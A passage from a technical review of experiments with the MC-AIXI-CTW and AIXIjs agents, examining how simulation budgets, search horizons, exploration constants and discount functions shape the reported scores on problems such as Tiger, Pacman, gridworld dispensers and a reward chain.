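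Tiger probably needs so many simulations because random rollouts make its total rewards noisy, with a standard deviation of about 100. After one report, listening has an expected reward of −1 and opening the likelier door has −6.5. If a flat planner with a perfect model divides 1,000 simulations equally among the three actions, it will open that door by mistake about one time in four. With 25,000 simulations, it will do so less than once in 3,000 decisions. The extra simulations make the average for each action more accurate, and the agent would need them even if it never planned beyond its next move.

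Tree search helps in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors. The agent's best plan is to play scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. No move has an advantage in that round, but if the agent loses to rock, it knows that rock comes next and can win with paper. With this plan, the agent is certain to win one round in four and averages zero in the others, which gives the 0.25 that ρUCT earned. In the flat planner's simulations, the agent answers the predictable rock with a random move, so scissors looks no better than the other moves. But an agent with no preference among its moves in the unpredictable rounds would earn only 0.10, so the flat planner's 0.20 is higher than this explanation predicts. Veness and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

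The tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the flat planner undervalues standing up. For the other problems, the budget sweep mostly measures how many samples are needed for a reliable average. The reported good performance with 1,000 simulations on most of them is therefore weak evidence of how many a problem would need if good play depended on a long, specific plan.

### How precise the scores are

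Veness and colleagues report neither standard errors nor the number of runs behind each score, but some problems are simple enough to estimate the noise from their rules. An agent that plays Tiger with the two-report rule opens about 1,360 doors in 5,000 cycles and meets the tiger 41 times, give or take 6. Each meeting scores 110 points less than finding the gold, so luck alone moves the average by about 0.14 per cycle, more than ten times the gap between 1.12 and 1.11. Noise of this size also explains how ρUCT could score slightly more than the 1.08 that the rule earns on average.

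Kuhn Poker has a similar problem. The agent wins or loses at least one chip every round, so an average over 5,000 rounds has a standard error of at least 0.014, a quarter of the 0.056 that perfect play earns. The score of 0.06 is consistent with perfect play, but also with clearly worse play. The gap in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors is less likely to be due to chance, at about three standard errors, and the gap of almost 5 points in Extended Tiger is far too large to be. These estimates cover only chance within one evaluation. A second learning run would produce a somewhat different model, and the published scores don't show how much this would change the results.

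At 10.6 seconds per action, one evaluation of 5,000 cycles in Tiger takes almost 15 hours. Reducing the standard error of the score from 0.14 to 0.05 would take eight times as many cycles, or about five days of computing for a single point on one curve.

Veness took more care over this in a later study with Shane Legg, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tested MC-AIXI and several simpler agents on large numbers of randomly generated environments and reported confidence intervals. The study also used common random numbers, comparing two agents on the same sample of environments so that neither could do better just by drawing easier ones. The same method would suit a budget sweep, because testing every budget on the same sequence of tiger positions and reports would remove much of the luck from the comparison.

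### Pacman

Veness and colleagues included Pacman to see how the agent copes with a problem far too large for it to solve. The agent learned for 250,000 cycles with a horizon of 4, a context depth of 96 and 500 simulations per planned action. The share of random actions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 8 per cent. At several points during learning, they evaluated the model for 5,000 cycles with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 simulations.

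The scores improved with both experience and search. By the end, the agent had learnt to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learnt to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them temporarily vulnerable. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food nearby and no ghost in sight. Its four-cycle horizon may be part of the reason, since it could not reach food from such a corridor in that time. But the agent in Veness and colleagues' 2009 draft also moved erratically there, with a horizon of 8 and 2.5 million cycles of experience.

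Pacman is the only one of the nine problems in which the agent still fell visibly short of good play at the largest budget tested. This makes it the most interesting case for the value of extra simulations, but also the hardest to interpret. Its optimum is unknown, so the fraction of the possible improvement that 5,000 simulations achieved is also unknown. The comparison with the flat planner leaves Pacman out, so the improvement could come from deeper plans or from less noisy averages. Noise is a real possibility because the game deducts 50 points for being caught and adds 100 for clearing the maze.

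The settings changed between versions here too. In the conference paper, Veness and colleagues used a horizon of 8 and a context depth of 64. In the journal version, they used a horizon of 4 and a context depth of 96, which reduces the computation per simulation by about 25 per cent according to the formula in the previous section. The published results don't show which combination plays better for the same computing time.

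### Better rollouts with 100 simulations

In the 2009 draft, Veness and colleagues describe a trial of learnt rollouts, in which a predictor of ρUCT's own choices selected the rollout actions instead of chance. Agents with 100 or 500 simulations per action played the Cheese Maze for 120,000 cycles. Their probability of taking a random action started at 0.9 and was multiplied by 0.999 every cycle, so after a few thousand cycles they planned almost every move.

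With 100 simulations and random rollouts, the agent averaged about −1 per cycle, the score of a mouse that wanders forever without hitting a wall or finding the cheese. With 100 simulations and learnt rollouts, the average rose above zero, so the mouse must have found the cheese in fewer than 11 moves on average. Veness and colleagues kept the budgets small to make the effect of the rollouts as large as possible.

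The predictor reuses some of what past searches found, so a simulation late in the agent's life is more useful than an early one, which a fixed count doesn't capture. The comparison is also by number of simulations, not by time. Predicting an action takes extra time, though probably not much. A move in the Cheese Maze has 2 bits and a percept has 9, so a predictor with contexts of similar length would add roughly a fifth to the time each simulated cycle takes.

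Unlike in the budget sweep, each agent in this trial learned its model while using its own budget, so a weak search could harm both its choices and the experience it learned from. The result for 100 simulations with random rollouts includes both effects, and they can't be separated afterwards.

### Computing time and the score

In all of these experiments, as in the theory, the environment did not change while the agent searched, so a slower search did not lower the score. In the Tiger problem, the tiger stayed behind the same door during the 10.6 seconds the agent took to decide whether to listen again. In Pacman, the ghosts did not move during the search.

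This also affects the comparison with other learning agents. Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two older algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Given the same number of cycles, MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat U-Tree on all eight of the smaller problems and Active-LZ on seven. There is no Active-LZ result for TicTacToe because that algorithm goes through every possible percept in each cycle, which would take too long there. The older algorithms store an estimate of each action's long-term value and look it up when they act. As Veness and colleagues acknowledge, they therefore need much less computation per decision, at least on small problems. U-Tree's tests for refining its model are slow, so Veness and colleagues chose settings that let it finish 50,000 cycles within two days. This is a limit of about 3.5 seconds per cycle, a third of the time MC-AIXI-CTW spent on each evaluated action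 in Tiger.

In the 2009 draft, Veness and colleagues call time one of the key resources in real decisions, and want an agent that can choose well with anything from 10 milliseconds to 10 days of thinking per action. ρUCT suits this aim because it is an anytime algorithm. But none of the nine problems has a deadline, so the experiments test how performance depends on the simulation budget, not whether the agent could complete that many simulations in the time available. In a later study, Legg and Veness limit the environment's running time instead, discarding any environment program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. The agent's score is its average total reward, however long it takes to choose its actions.

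## AIXIjs: a fixed number of samples per move

AIXIjs runs in a web browser while people watch, so it had to finish a whole experiment in about ten seconds, which MC-AIXI-CTW could take for a single move. John Aslanides wrote most of it for a master's thesis at the Australian National University. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes about 6,000 lines of JavaScript that run on the user's own computer. The user picks a demonstration and sets the grid size, the search horizon and the number of simulations per action. The program plots the agent's reward as it runs, and afterwards the user can play back the agent's moves.

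AIXIjs was also a research tool. Theorists had proposed several variants of AIXI that explore in different ways and had proved theorems about their long-run behaviour, but nobody had compared them in experiments. In AIXIjs, most of these agents share one planner and differ by a few lines of code. As in the theory, the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. In the sample program in Aslanides's *AIXIjs* repository, the main loop gets an action from the agent and only then advances the environment.

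### A hidden dispenser and two models

Most of the experiments take place in a maze on a 10×10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile hides a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spends there. It looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only by stepping on it and receiving a reward. The agent loses 1 for each step over an empty tile and more for walking into a wall. The best plan is to go to the dispenser and stay there.

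Aslanides wrote two models with built-in knowledge of the maze. He did not use the context-tree model from MC-AIXI-CTW because it would have learnt too slowly for a demonstration lasting a couple of hundred cycles.

The first, $\mathcal M_{\text{loc}}$, is a mixture of up to 100 models, one for each tile where the dispenser could be. The agent knows the map and the reward probability, and knows that there is only one dispenser. If it visits a tile and gets no reward, that tile's weight falls to a quarter of its previous value, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. The first reward reduces the weights of all the other models to zero, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

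The second, $\mathcal M_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, treats every tile separately and lets the agent learn the map as well. It gives a tile visited $n$ times without reward a probability of $1/(n+2)$ of being a dispenser. Finding one dispenser does not change the probabilities for other tiles, so the agent still has a reason to explore.

It is not clear which model works better. In the thesis, AIξ (the agent that plans with a Bayesian mixture over a chosen set of models) earned considerably less with the Dirichlet model than with $\mathcal M_{\text{loc}}$. The thesis attributes this to the Dirichlet model's weaker prior knowledge. In the 2017 paper, Aslanides and colleagues report that AIξ earned significantly more with the Dirichlet model, which they attribute to the agent's stronger motive to explore. Both explanations are reasonable, so any single comparison on this grid should be interpreted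 cautiously.

### From a clock to a count

AIXIjs plans with ρUCT, and a "sample" is one simulation. According to Aslanides, the reference code for MC-AIXI-CTW stops its search at a time limit. He replaced the time limit with a fixed number of simulations, κ, "to ensure consistency across our experiments".

AIXIjs runs in a browser, and switching off its plots makes it about twice as fast. With a time limit, the same agent would therefore search about twice as much with the plots hidden. A fixed number of samples prevents this, but its disadvantage is that a simulation takes much longer for some agents than for others, and the count doesn't show the difference.

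The usual settings, and the ranges that Aslanides calls typical, were:

| Setting | Usual value | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per action (κ) | 600 | 400–2,000 |
| Search horizon (m) | 6 | 2–12 |
| Cycles per run | 200 | 50–500 |
| Side of the grid | 10 | 5–10 |
| Discount factor per cycle (γ) | 0.99 | 0.8–1 |

He normally averaged 50 runs for each agent. With the usual settings, one run took about 10 seconds on a 3 GHz desktop computer, or 50 milliseconds per action. The 50 runs would take less than ten minutes, compared with almost 15 hours for a single evaluation of MC-AIXI-CTW on the Tiger problem. This speed made it practical to show how much the results varied between runs, which Veness and colleagues had not done.

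### What a simulation costs

Aslanides gives the worst-case time to choose one action as

$$O(\kappa\, m\, |\mathcal M|\, |\mathcal A|)$$

where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models in the mixture and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. In each simulated cycle, the planner compares the available actions and updates every model in the mixture.

Each cycle, learning from a real percept requires one update of every model, while planning with κ = 600 and $m=6$ requires 3,600. Aslanides concludes that well over 99 per cent of the running time goes into planning.

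The formula is a loose upper bound. Comparing actions and updating models are separate steps, so their operation counts should add rather than multiply. With 5 actions and 100 models, a simulated cycle takes about 105 operations, not 500. The bound is also loose for KL-KSA, an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about which model is true. Aslanides says this agent's computation grows quadratically with the number of models, which would multiply the work by 100 when there are 100 models. But measuring the uncertainty takes only one more pass through the models in each simulated cycle, so it should roughly double the work.

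Agents with the same κ can also differ in how many simulations they reuse. If the last percept did not change the weights of the models, AIXIjs keeps the part of the search tree that is still relevant. If it did, AIXIjs discards the whole tree, even though simulations that already included that percept would still be valid. Aslanides does not explain why.

With $\mathcal M_{\text{loc}}$, nearly every step before the agent finds the dispenser changes some weights, so AIξ starts almost every search from an empty tree. Once it has found the dispenser, it keeps part of the tree in every cycle. Its actions are therefore based on the most simulations when it only has to stand still. AIμ knows the true environment from the start, so it has nothing to learn and should always keep its tree. When AIμ and AIξ both run 600 new simulations, AIμ has the larger total, counting those kept from earlier cycles.

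### Plans that go in circles

Even with this advantage, AIμ earned less on average than the best possible policy. It knew the map and the dispenser's location, so the shortfall could not come from an incorrect model. Aslanides attributes it to the planner, which wastes simulations on plans such as left, right, left, right.

Moving left and then right in the maze changes nothing, but ρUCT stores histories, so a history with those two extra moves is a new node in the tree. Over six cycles, five actions make 15,625 different plans. From the corner of a grid without inner walls, each plan ends on one of 28 tiles. A planner that recognised tiles could combine results from different routes to the same tile, but ρUCT has to estimate the value of each route separately. Aslanides and colleagues call this "quite wasteful" but unavoidable for a planner that makes no assumptions about its environment.

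Six hundred simulations can be too few. Suppose the dispenser is six moves away at the end of a straight corridor, so only one of the 15,625 plans reaches it within the horizon. A planner that chose all its actions at random would find the reward in about 3 per cent of searches. ρUCT does better because it soon uses fewer simulations on moves that hit the walls. That leaves three moves per cycle (forwards, backwards or standing still) and 729 plans, but a planner choosing among those at random would still find the reward in fewer than half of its searches.

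Some of the measured shortfall may have a more mundane cause. The formula that Aslanides prints for the best possible average reward is

$$\bar r_t^{\,*}=\frac{D}{t}\,r_w+\theta\, r_c$$

where $D$ is the distance to the dispenser, $r_w=-1$ the reward for a step, θ the payout probability and $r_c=100$ the payment. This subtracts the cost of the walk but still counts income from the dispenser during the walk. For a dispenser 10 steps away, the formula overstates the best average over 200 cycles by about 3.75 points. If the optimal curve in his plot follows the formula, even a perfect planner would have fallen short of it. Still, AIμ's score rose to the optimum when Aslanides gave it more simulations, so limited search probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

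### The agents that beat AIξ

The Square agent and the Shannon agent ignore reward and seek percepts to which their mixture assigns low probability. If $\xi(e)$ is the probability of percept $e$, the Square agent receives $-\xi(e)$ for it and the Shannon agent receives $-\log\xi(e)$. Once they have found the dispenser under $\mathcal M_{\text{loc}}$, its irregular rewards are the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, so they stay on its tile and collect reward without seeking it.

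Both agents earned more reward than AIξ, the only one of the three designed to maximise it. All three had the same prior, discount factor, horizon and budget of 600 simulations. Aslanides had expected AIξ's performance to be an upper bound for any Bayesian agent with the same models and prior. He considered two explanations, that the planner finds sources of noise more easily than sources of reward, or that the code has a bug that affects only reward-seeking agents. He thought the first implausible because rerunning the experiment with 2,000 simulations for AIξ gave a similar result, and the second because the agents differ in only one line of code. He called the result an "enigma" and listed it among the open questions at the end of the thesis.

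The first explanation may be stronger than he suggested. Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 75 tiles, so the first step onto one of them yields a reward with probability 0.01. In 99 out of 100 simulations, AIξ gets −1 for that step, the same as on a tile it has already ruled out. The Square agent gets −0.99 in those simulations, against −1 on a known tile, so nearly every simulation gives the new tile a slight advantage. When the rare rewards are included, AIξ would need about four times as many simulations as the Square agent to detect the advantage of a single step equally reliably. With 2,000 simulations, AIξ had 3.3 times as many. But the same calculation for the Shannon agent gives a factor of only 1.5, so this can't be the full explanation.

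Another problem is that the upper bound holds for an agent that plans exactly and considers its whole future. AIξ in AIXIjs planned six cycles ahead in a run of 200, and Aslanides doesn't report a longer horizon for the second attempt. Extra simulations make the estimates for those six cycles more accurate, but the agent still ignores everything after them. There is no theorem that the best six-cycle plan for reward must earn more over 200 cycles than the best six-cycle plan for noise.

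Tripling the number of simulations, κ, did not fix the problem in this experiment. Planning may still have been inadequate, because a longer horizon might have helped.

### Changing one planning setting at a time

Aslanides tested the planner by varying κ, $m$ and the exploration constant $C$, which controls how much ρUCT favours actions with few visits. He used AIμ so that a poor model could not affect the results. He varied one setting at a time and kept the others at κ = 600, $m=6$ and $C=1$.

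With very few simulations, AIμ never found the dispenser, even though its model included the dispenser's location. Its policy approaches a random walk as κ falls towards zero. Its average reward converged to the optimum as κ increased. Aslanides judged 400 simulations a realistic baseline for this maze.

Aslanides regards 400 simulations as only a loose lower bound for AIξ, because sampling from a mixture makes the simulated rewards noisier. The planner picks a model at random and then samples a percept from that model. His usual budget of 600 was 1.5 times the baseline for an agent that had nothing to learn, but he also used it for agents with a harder planning problem. He reports no similar test of κ for AIξ, apart from the second attempt with 2,000 simulations.

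Changing the horizon made little difference in the gridworld, which Aslanides attributes to the exponential growth in the number of plans. Increasing $m$ from 6 to 12 raises the number of action sequences from 15,625 to 244 million, and 600 simulations are no better at covering the longer plans. He adds that AIξ can often manage with a horizon of only 2, because it can move towards neighbouring tiles that might hold the dispenser, as long as the maze doesn't have too many dead ends.

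This test cannot show whether a longer horizon would help if κ rose along with it. Other results from AIXIjs suggest that the short horizon mattered. Aslanides and colleagues found that AIξ performed worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it did so with probability 0.75, although a reliable dispenser should be easier to learn. When the dispenser is reliable, one visit is enough to rule out a tile. The agent quickly eliminates the nearby tiles, and the remaining candidates may all be more than six moves away, beyond the planner's horizon. In another demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent replace all its future rewards with an enormous number. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until that tile was within six moves, then went straight to it.

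For the third setting, Aslanides used a different environment, a chain in which the agent has two actions. One pays 4 immediately and returns it to the start. The other pays nothing until the agent has gone all the way along the chain, when it pays 1,000. His chain had a length of 6, so the patient policy earns about 167 per cycle on average and the impatient one earns 4. AIμ found the patient policy only with a horizon of at least 6. With a sufficient horizon, the result depended on $C$:

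- At 0.01, the agent kept taking the small reward. The search settled on it too early and rarely tried the long plan.
- At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the agent performed optimally.
- At 1, 5 and 10, it found the large reward, but too unreliably for an optimal average. The search spread its simulations over too many plans.

The same 600 simulations could therefore produce either the best policy or a very poor one, depending on $C$. Aslanides used $C=1$ when he varied κ in the gridworld, and this was one of the values that did badly on the chain. The best value may well be different in the gridworld, where the rewards are on a different scale. But the 400-simulation figure applies only to $C=1$, and AIμ might have needed fewer if Aslanides had tuned $C$ and κ together.

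The Shannon agent had a related problem. ρUCT divides its value estimates by the range of possible rewards, but the Shannon agent's reward has no upper limit, because $-\log\xi(e)$ grows without bound as $\xi(e)$ approaches zero. Aslanides had to set a limit, and chose 1,000. This made ordinary differences in value tiny next to the exploration bonus, as if he had greatly increased $C$. With the Dirichlet model and the usual budget, the Shannon agent explored 73 per cent of the maze in 200 cycles, compared with 87 per cent for the Square agent. Aslanides thinks the scaling was the likely reason for the difference.

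### Thompson sampling with equal samples and equal time

Thompson sampling is another way to make a Bayesian agent explore. The agent picks one model at random according to the current weights, acts as if that model were true, then picks again. In theory it keeps each model for one effective horizon, the number of cycles that holds nearly all of the discount weight. ρUCT can't search nearly that far ahead, so AIXIjs keeps each model for the search horizon $m$ instead.

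An agent that uses Thompson sampling, unlike AIξ, is proven to eventually perform optimally in a broad class of environments, but it did much worse than AIξ in the gridworld. Aslanides and colleagues found that its average reward with 600 simulations and a horizon of 6 was low and varied widely between runs. Aslanides reports in the thesis that none of 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 cycles.

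His first reason is that the agent wastes time at empty tiles. It walks to the tile where its chosen model puts the dispenser and waits there until it is time to pick another model, but if the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75, four cycles without one are enough to be more than 99 per cent sure that the tile is empty. His second reason is that if the chosen tile is more than $m$ moves away, the planner finds no reward within its horizon, and the agent does nothing useful until the next pick. A shorter horizon would reduce the first problem, and a longer one would reduce the second. AIξ avoids this dilemma because its mixture gives some weight to every tile it hasn't ruled out, including nearby ones.

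The second problem must have been common. On a 10×10 grid without inner walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six moves of the starting corner. An agent in that corner that picks a tile at random would choose one out of range 72% of the time, and walls make some routes longer.

This comparison gave both agents the same number of simulations, but not the same amount of computation. AIξ has to update up to 100 models in every simulated cycle, while Thompson sampling updates only its chosen model. By Aslanides's formula, Thompson sampling therefore needs less computation per simulation by a factor of $|\mathcal M|$, or about 100. If the operations for comparing actions and updating models are added instead, the factor is closer to 17 (105 operations against 6). Either way, Thompson sampling finished its 600 simulations much sooner and then had to stop.

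Aslanides and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, giving each agent 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10. AIξ still did better than Thompson sampling, but by a smaller margin. At the speeds Aslanides reports for his desktop computer, AIξ could have run about 700 to 1,400 ten-cycle simulations in 100 milliseconds, which is close to its earlier budget, and Thompson sampling could have run more than ten thousand.

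Giving each agent the same number of simulations tests how well it decides from a fixed number of imagined futures, regardless of how long they take to compute. Giving each agent the same amount of time tests which one performs better on a given computer, so an agent with a faster model has an advantage. Equal time is usually the more relevant comparison for someone building a working agent. Someone studying exploration may prefer equal simulations, because the result doesn't depend on how efficiently the programmer wrote each model.

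The horizon changed along with the budget. On the open grid, a horizon of 10 brings 64 of the 100 tiles within range of the starting corner instead of 28. Thompson sampling would benefit from that even without more simulations, although it would also spend longer on each wrong guess. The longer horizon could also have hurt AIξ, because it increased the number of possible plans from 15,625 to almost ten million while the number of simulations changed little. So the gap may have narrowed because Thompson sampling improved, because AIξ got worse, or both. The paper does not include the two experiments that would separate the effects of the horizon and the budget: 600 simulations with a horizon of 10, and 100 milliseconds with a horizon of 6.

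Later work on AIXIjs returned to a fixed number of simulations per move. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They proved that its performance approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. The proof assumes Inq can find the most informative plan of any length, but in the experiments it had 600 simulations per move and a horizon of 6.

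Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid. It did better on a 20×20 grid, probably because Thompson sampling kept choosing dispensers beyond its horizon. On an open 20×20 grid, only 7 per cent of the tiles are within six moves of the starting corner. Inq uses the whole mixture to work out what it might learn, so each of its simulations should take more computation. Cohen and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of simulations, and Inq's advantage could be smaller at equal time.

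## Discounting, short horizons and the Monte Carlo AIμ experiments

The usual AIXIjs agent planned six cycles ahead, although its objective gave weight to rewards hundreds of cycles away. Those weights come from a discount function, which sets how much a future reward counts compared with one received now.

### Discount functions and the effective horizon

At age $t$, an agent with a discount function looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

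$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^t_k\,r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in cycle $k$ and $\gamma^t_k$ is its weight. Common choices are:

- Geometric discounting, $\gamma^t_k=\gamma^{k-t}$. Each further cycle of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor.
- Hyperbolic discounting, $\gamma^t_k=1/(1+s(k-t))$. The weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, and a larger $s$ makes the fall steeper. Some researchers use it to model human impatience.
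- Power discounting, $\gamma^t_k=k^{-\beta}$. The weights flatten as the agent ages. With β = 1.01, a reward five cycles away counts 16 per cent as much as an immediate one in cycle 1, and 95 per cent as much in cycle 100.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of cycles that leaves at most a fraction ε of the total weight uncovered:

$$H^t_\gamma(\varepsilon)=\min\left\{H:\frac{\sum_{k\ge t+H}\gamma^t_k}{\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^t_k}\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

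Under geometric discounting, a horizon of $H$ cycles leaves a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the total discount weight uncovered. AIXIjs normally used γ = 0.99, so six cycles cover only 5.9 per cent of the weight ($1-0.99^6\approx 0.059$). Covering 95 per cent takes 299 cycles ($\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99\approx 298.1$), which is longer than the usual run of 200. Six cycles would cover 95 per cent only if γ were about 0.61 or less.

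The discount factor has little effect within those six cycles, since the sixth reward still has a weight of 0.95. The seventh should have a weight of 0.94, but the planner gives it zero, so nearly all the discounting comes from the cut-off.

The planner's cut-off can also make an agent with time-consistent preferences inconsistent. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents whose discount function changes with age. They showed that such an agent keeps to its earlier plans if and only if the weights it gives future rewards at each age are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but a fixed search horizon breaks it because a reward one cycle beyond the horizon has no weight now and a positive weight one cycle later.

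### Six cycles in place of 299

BayesExp, like Thompson sampling, uses the effective horizon to decide how long to explore. It acts like AIξ until the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, then seeks information for one effective horizon. Aslanides and colleagues note that both agents rely on the effective horizon for their optimality. In the proofs, ε can shrink towards zero over time, so the periods of exploration get longer. With γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens them from 299 cycles to 459.

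AIXIjs uses the search horizon $m$ in place of the effective horizon for both agents. Aslanides does this because the planner's reach is limited and because the effective horizon has no exact formula for general discount functions. He argues that the substitution distorts the agent's behaviour no more than planning to a finite horizon already does.

The substitution seems fair for short experiments, where it may even have helped. A Thompson sampler that kept each model for 299 cycles would use only its first sampled model throughout a 200-cycle run. But the optimality theorem no longer covers the agent, so its scores in AIXIjs are not evidence for or against the theorem.

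A fixed horizon is easier to justify if the discount weights fall fast enough. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on returns over $H$ steps to discount sequences that decay faster than a geometric sequence, for which a single value of $H$ can cover 95 per cent of the weight at every age. This excludes power discounting, because its effective horizon grows with the agent's age. With β = 2, that horizon is about 19 times the agent's age.

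### A reward at the end of a chain

The chain environment in AIXIjs, with a small immediate reward for the impatient action and a large final one for the patient action, separates the effects of $m$ and κ well. Aslanides gives example rewards of 5 and 100 for a chain of six steps. Always being patient earns an average of 16.7 per cycle, against 5 for always being impatient. If the agent is at the start and the planner has a horizon of 5, no simulation can reach the 100, so the best plan it can find is to take the small reward five times, for a total of 25. A patient first move can earn at most 20. More simulations make the patient move less likely, since with ten the agent might choose it by luck, but with a million it will almost certainly choose the impatient one.

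With a horizon of 6, one of the 64 possible plans reaches the large reward. A simulation that picks every action at random finds it with probability 1/64, so ten simulations miss it 85 per cent of the time and 100 miss it 21 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once requires 191 simulations. A chain of ten steps with a horizon of 10 requires about 3,070, and 20 steps require about 3.1 million.

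A planner that builds no tree will choose the impatient first move however many simulations it runs, even if some of them find the large reward. Its simulated later moves are all random, so an impatient first move earns $5+5\times2.5=17.5$ on average. A patient first move earns 12.5 from later small rewards and $100/32\approx3.1$ from the large one, for a total of 15.6. ρUCT can do better because, once a simulation has found the large reward, it can send more simulations down the same path. Until then, the patient moves have earned less than the impatient ones, so only the exploration bonus keeps ρUCT trying them.

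### The Monte Carlo AIμ experiments

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests how discounting changes AIμ's behaviour on a six-step chain with rewards of 4 and 1,000, the same as in Aslanides's planning tests. Over 200 cycles, the patient policy earns 33,000 and the impatient one 792.

| Discounting | Values tested | m | C | κ | Behaviour |
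|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | Impatient up to 0.4, erratic at 0.5, patient from 0.6 |
| Hyperbolic | s from 1 to 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | Patient below 1.8, impatient from 1.8 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 | Impatient for about 100 cycles, then mixed, then patient |

The hyperbolic discounting results follow Lamont and colleagues' short conference version. The longer version reverses the inequality, which must be a mistake, since a larger $s$ makes the agent give less weight to future rewards.

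Lamont and colleagues also checked whether the agent kept to its plans. After each search, they compared the second action of the best plan in the tree with what the agent did in the next cycle. They ignored later actions because plans are unreliable near the horizon. Geometric and power discounting produced no inconsistent actions. Hyperbolic discounting produced them only at $s=1.8$, where they occurred in every cycle. Each time, the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then set off along the chain. They call this eternal procrastination.

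The power-discounting agent earned 15,412, corresponding to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues write on their conference poster that the growing effective horizon directly caused the agent's change of policy around cycle 100.

### Which behaviour came from discounting

The chain is deterministic and the agent knows it, so the exact plan is easy to work out by hand. That plan matches some of these results but not others.

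Geometric discounting fits best. From the start of the chain, going for the large reward is worthwhile if $1000\gamma^5$ exceeds $4(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^5)$, which holds for γ above about 0.36. Lamont and colleagues say that the planner needs a horizon of at least 7 to find the large reward, whereas Aslanides found 6 sufficient. If the first trip takes seven moves, the threshold is about 0.44. Either way, the discount function explains the impatience at γ = 0.3 and below. It doesn't explain the erratic behaviour at 0.5, where the large reward is worth two to four times as much as the small ones it replaces. Lamont and colleagues attribute that behaviour to inaccurate search, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. ρUCT divides values by the horizon times the range of rewards, here 10,000, so even a difference of 23 points shrinks to 0.0023.

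Procrastination is the right kind of behaviour for hyperbolic discounting, but it occurs here at the wrong value of $s$. If $s=10$ and we ignore any small rewards after the large one, setting off now is worth $1000/51=19.6$, while taking one small reward first is worth $4+1000/61=20.4$, so the agent waits. Looking one cycle ahead, it values setting off then at 16.4 and waiting again at 14.4, so it plans to leave in the next cycle. But when that cycle arrives, the first comparison applies again and the agent keeps waiting.

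With exact planning, however, this reversal starts only at about $s=8$ (or between 5 and 6 if the trip takes seven moves). At $s=1.8$, setting off at once is worth 100 and waiting one cycle is worth 89. The agent should have been patient at every value tested. Hyperbolic discounting also can't explain why Lamont and colleagues recorded impatient agents planning to take the small reward ten times in a row, because a plan that sets off after one small reward is worth more, however large $s$ is.

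The power-discounting result has the same problem. In cycle 1, the large reward is worth $1000\times6^{-1.01}\approx164$ and six small ones are worth about 10 in total, so an exact planner would be patient from the start. For it to stay impatient until cycle 100, β would have to be about 100.

The search settings could also explain the switch. Power discounting reduces all the weights as the agent ages, so by cycle 100 every reward in the search counts about a hundredth as much as in cycle 1. The exploration constant $C$ stays at 0.001, so its effective value relative to the rewards rises to about 0.1. When Aslanides varied $C$ on the same chain, AIμ was stuck on the small reward at 0.01 and played optimally from 0.05 to 0.5. The ageing agent's effective value would pass 0.01 at about cycle 10 and 0.05 at about cycle 50. The comparison is rough because the horizons and budgets differed, but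 it would put the change from impatience to patience at a plausible age.

Lamont and colleagues noticed that the weights shrink, and lowered $C$ because a higher value made the agent erratic. A simple way to test whether the search causes the switch at cycle 100 would be to rescale the weights in every cycle so that the current reward always has full weight. Rescaling doesn't change any exactly computed plan, so if it removed the switch, the search would be the cause.

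Two actions over seven cycles allow only 128 plans, so trying each plan once would have found the best one. ρUCT had 100,000 simulations, so their number can't be the whole problem. The result depends on how ρUCT distributed them, unless the program's discount function differs from the printed formula. Lamont and colleagues add that reproducing the hyperbolic results on other versions of AIXIjs may require different search settings, which also suggests that the discount function alone didn't determine the results.

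### Depth against number of simulations

With a fixed amount of computing time, a longer horizon means fewer simulations. The table below shows different combinations of horizon and number of simulations that use the 3,600 simulated cycles of the usual AIXIjs settings. It assumes that the chain is exactly as long as the horizon and that the simulations choose every move at random.

| m | κ | Chance that one simulation finds the reward | Chance that the whole search finds it |
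|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 1 in 64 | 99.99% |
| 8 | 450 | 1 in 256 | 83% |
| 10 | 360 | 1 in 1,024 | 30% |
| 12 | 300 | 1 in 4,096 | 7% |
| 20 | 180 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.02% |

As the horizon grows, the number of simulations per plan falls, mostly because the number of plans doubles with every extra cycle even when there are only two actions. The total number of simulations falls only in inverse proportion to the horizon.

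When the horizon is longer than the chain, a random simulation finds the large reward more often because it can also start the chain late. With a six-step chain and a horizon of 10, it finds the reward 4.7 per cent of the time, three times as often as with a horizon of 6. But 20 of the 48 successful sequences begin with the impatient move, so finding the reward is weaker evidence about which action to take now.

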